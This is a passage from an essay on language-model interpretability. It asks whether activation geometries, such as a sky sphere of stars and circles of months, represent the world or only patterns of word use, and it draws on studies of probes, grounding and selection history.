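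Stars are a better test because their positions don't depend on how people see or talk. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", with X replaced by one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted a linear map from the eight main directions of variation in a layer to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of the models, including Mistral Large 2, the best layers gave a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a constellation typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

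The sphere represents at most where objects appear in the sky as seen from Earth, since distance from its centre had no consistent relation to how far away a star is. It also doesn't seem to copy the coordinates printed in star catalogues. Those coordinates work like longitude, which jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, so a flat chart puts neighbours on either side of the jump at opposite edges. The main directions showed no sign of this separation.

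But word use could still explain the sphere. If the association between two names depends only on the angle between the objects in the sky, and weakens as the angle grows, the stars would lie on a sphere for the same reason the months lie on a circle, because the slowest-varying patterns on a sphere, after the constant one, are its three coordinates. Berdnikov and Liokumovich raise this explanation and leave it open. The sphere almost vanished from the same main directions when the prompts were about other things, such as an object's age or discoverer.

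They also didn't change any activations, so there is no evidence yet that the models use the sphere. When they asked for coordinates directly, the models that could reason before answering placed most objects to within one degree, far more precisely than the sphere would allow. Mistral Large 2 had further training to follow instructions, so on Williams's account it may well have the task of giving true answers about the sky, but we don't know whether the sphere helps it do so.

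Constellations linked by myth would be useful test cases. Orion and Scorpius are on nearly opposite sides of the sky, but writers mention them together because in Greek myth a scorpion killed Orion. If the sphere follows word use, the two should be closer together on it than they are in the sky.

### Does the world explain the words?

Perhaps a feature can represent both days and the words for them, since the world largely explains why people write as they do. "Ski" goes with "December" because snow falls in northern winters. Lupyan et al. (2026) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a powerful enough learner exposed to language "learns a compressed model of the world". Coelho Mollo and Millière hold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a state can carry information about something in the world through a long, indirect chain, but that it also needs a suitable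 history of selection to represent that thing.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that models detect patterns in how people describe the world, not in the world itself. Learning from descriptions does not establish this, because a historian of ancient Rome also learns mostly from descriptions, and nobody concludes that the historian thinks only about them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues more carefully that neighbouring places have similar associations in text, so a probe can recover their locations from a model that has learned the associations without building a map.

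Williams also points out that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or in the future, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a serious problem for theories that tie a state's content to what is present when the state occurs. It matters less for a structural theory, because people can write about December in July without disturbing the pattern that links "December" to "January" and "ski".

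The history of selection is a bigger problem. A frog may be unable to tell a fly from a black pellet, but only the fly feeds it, so evolution can favour catching flies. Next-token training has no equivalent. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if no text could distinguish them. Poland before and just after an unreported change of capital is nearly such a pair. The model can't tell them apart, and its training wouldn't reward it for doing so.

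So the world's influence on text isn't enough to give the month circle calendar content. The calendar would have to explain the model's success better than patterns of word use do, and nobody has yet run the experiment that compares the two explanations. A model trained only on text may still represent things other than text, because most differences in the world eventually affect what people write.

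### The same question for a single direction

The same problem arises for labels of single directions, since the texts that activate a "Monday" direction usually contain the word "Monday". Researchers can test the label with expressions that don't use the word, such as "the day after Sunday" or the French "lundi". If these also activate the direction, it doesn't represent just the English word, but it could still represent a pattern of use that all these expressions share rather than the day itself.

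In Prieto and colleagues' network for compressing lists of words, labels describe what the network represents more accurately than the circular shape does. The label "the word 'December' is in the passage" describes one direction exactly, whereas someone who relied on the circle might conclude that the network represents the time of year. But we can identify the right label because we know what the inputs are, and a language model's activations don't come with that information.

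Curves have an advantage over single directions when two candidate domains have different structures. A hundred years on a curve give 4,950 pairwise distances to compare with the calendar and with patterns in text, and researchers can change the spacing to see which match matters to the network's behavior. A single direction has no such distances. Researchers can strengthen or weaken it, but the effect on talk of Monday would be the same whether the direction represents the day or its name.
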